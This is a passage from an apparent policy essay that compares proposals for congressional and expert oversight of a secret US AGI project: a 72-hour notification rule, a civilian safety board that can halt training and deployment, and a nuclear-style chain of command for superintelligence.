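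Those interviews are the best part of the proposal, because it is harder for several reviewers to sustain a false story under questioning than for officials to write a reassuring page. Malik and colleagues admit that they know of no direct test of this idea in classified oversight, and that legislators often neglect such laborious work.

They scored six oversight bodies on whether they could take on the job.

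| Body | Legal access to secrets | Power to compel evidence | Closed sessions | Public findings | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with redactions | Cannot examine ongoing operations |
| United States | Yes | Yes | Yes | Limited | Intelligence committees cover covert action, not military operations |
| India | No | No | No | No | No legal right to secret briefings |
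| Germany | Yes, but the government can refuse | No | Yes | Limited | No authority over the military's cyber forces |
| France | Yes | Limited | Yes | Limited | Cannot see ongoing operations or the orders behind them |
| Australia | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Cannot review particular operations |

Five of the six bodies have some legal access to secrets, but at most one, the US intelligence committees, could lawfully receive the proposed notice today. The British and Australian bodies score well overall but cannot review an ongoing operation. Malik and colleagues explain this as a bargain in which governments shared secrets on condition that legislators would not second-guess operations in progress.

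As a check, they had three copies of a language model score the bodies separately. The copies' scores matched the researchers' exactly in only 53 percent of cases, but came within one step in 94 percent. In the copies' scores, too, only the United States could clearly receive such a notice. This gives some support to the main finding, but copies of one model are likely to share the same mistakes.

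The proposed reform borrows from Canada, where a minister can delay a review of an ongoing operation but must give reasons and lift the delay when the operation ends. Legislators would get the record at the time and examine it properly later. To close a loophole they found in their own rule, Malik and colleagues also want the duty to notify to begin with the authorization. If it began only after officials completed an internal finding, officials could avoid it by never making one.

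Congress would get a dated record and witnesses to question, which is more than the eight usually get. But the paper understates what American law already requires, because it contrasts quarterly cyber briefings with a 48-hour rule for raids on individuals and omits the separate 48-hour rule for sensitive cyber operations. The plan would still add useful detail, and some notices might arrive before an attack.

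For a secret AI project, the larger gap is that the rule covers only the deployment of a weapon, not training a model, continuing after a warning or letting the model do research inside the project. It also would not require anyone's agreement. A government could authorize an attack on Monday, launch it on Tuesday and notify legislators on Wednesday.

### A board that could say no

Hastings-Woodhouse covers the stages that the 72-hour rule leaves out. Her proposal assumes that the US government has brought development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at all intellectual tasks, into a single project. She does not argue for or against centralizing development this way.

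Congress would create a civilian board of technical experts with the legal power to approve or stop important steps. The project would need a supermajority of the board before it could:

- begin the main training run
- move from that run to further training
- use the model inside the project
- give it access to new systems, data or computing power

At each point, the technical teams would have to show that going ahead was safe. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody can yet produce a complete safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, and concludes that the project would probably have to pause at times.

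Any technical employee, however junior, could trigger a short halt, but more senior people would have to approve a longer one. Employees could also dissent anonymously through a representative. This addresses the problem of briefers who hear only what managers want to pass on, at least inside the project.

Her model for the board is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has up to five members, no more than three from one party. The president nominates them and the Senate confirms them. Congress would therefore set the board's powers and help choose its members. An inspector general could also send Congress reports twice a year, with public versions that leave out sensitive material.

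In the worked example, the board could stop the project after the safety warning, while the eight leaders could only ask the president to stop it. The board would also have the expertise they lack. A board inside the executive branch would probably avoid the constitutional problem with a congressional veto, though its independence would depend partly on whether the president could fire members who voted no.

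But a technical board cannot give democratic consent to the project itself. Urgent reports about dangerous abilities would go to the board, executive officials and internal monitors, not to Congress. The board would judge safety as far as possible and leave strategic use to others, so it might approve a model as safe enough without deciding whether the president should use it against China. Hastings-Woodhouse also leaves the risk of concentrated power outside the scope of her report, though that risk is one of the main reasons to want elected representatives involved.

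### A chain of command for superintelligence

Harris and Harris argue that if a project succeeded in building and controlling superintelligence, a handful of people could use it without anyone else approving or even knowing. They want checks in place well before then, because the people in charge might otherwise become too powerful to restrain.

Harris and Harris take as their model the command system for nuclear weapons, which has to balance fast decisions with democratic control. Commanders below the president can sometimes have authority to launch them, subject to other checks. An AI project might similarly let operators make narrow, urgent decisions and send larger ones to someone more accountable. The analogy has limits, as they recognize. A nuclear commander mainly chooses whether to launch and at what, while someone using a superintelligent system could ask it to do almost anything.

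They therefore raise questions a project would have to answer, including how many people must independently approve a major decision, how to check the instructions people give the AI, and how to remove a compromised leader. They also suggest that nobody should use a highly persuasive model alone. Overseers should talk directly and constantly to the researchers, and people who report problems should have legal protection.

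These ideas would help with the later decisions in the example. Requiring several people to approve an attack would make it harder for one official to misuse the system, and direct contact with researchers would give overseers better information. Harris and Harris think credible democratic oversight would also help the United States win allies. They recommend as much transparency as the project can manage, which is hard to reconcile with telling only eight members of Congress.

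The report gives Congress a smaller role than its language suggests. Members would have to approve major government funding, and the project would be "ultimately responsible to elected representatives of the popular will." But the chain-of-command section does not identify those representatives, specify what they must be told, or give them a vote on deployment. A president could therefore claim to meet that standard by briefing the Gang of Eight.
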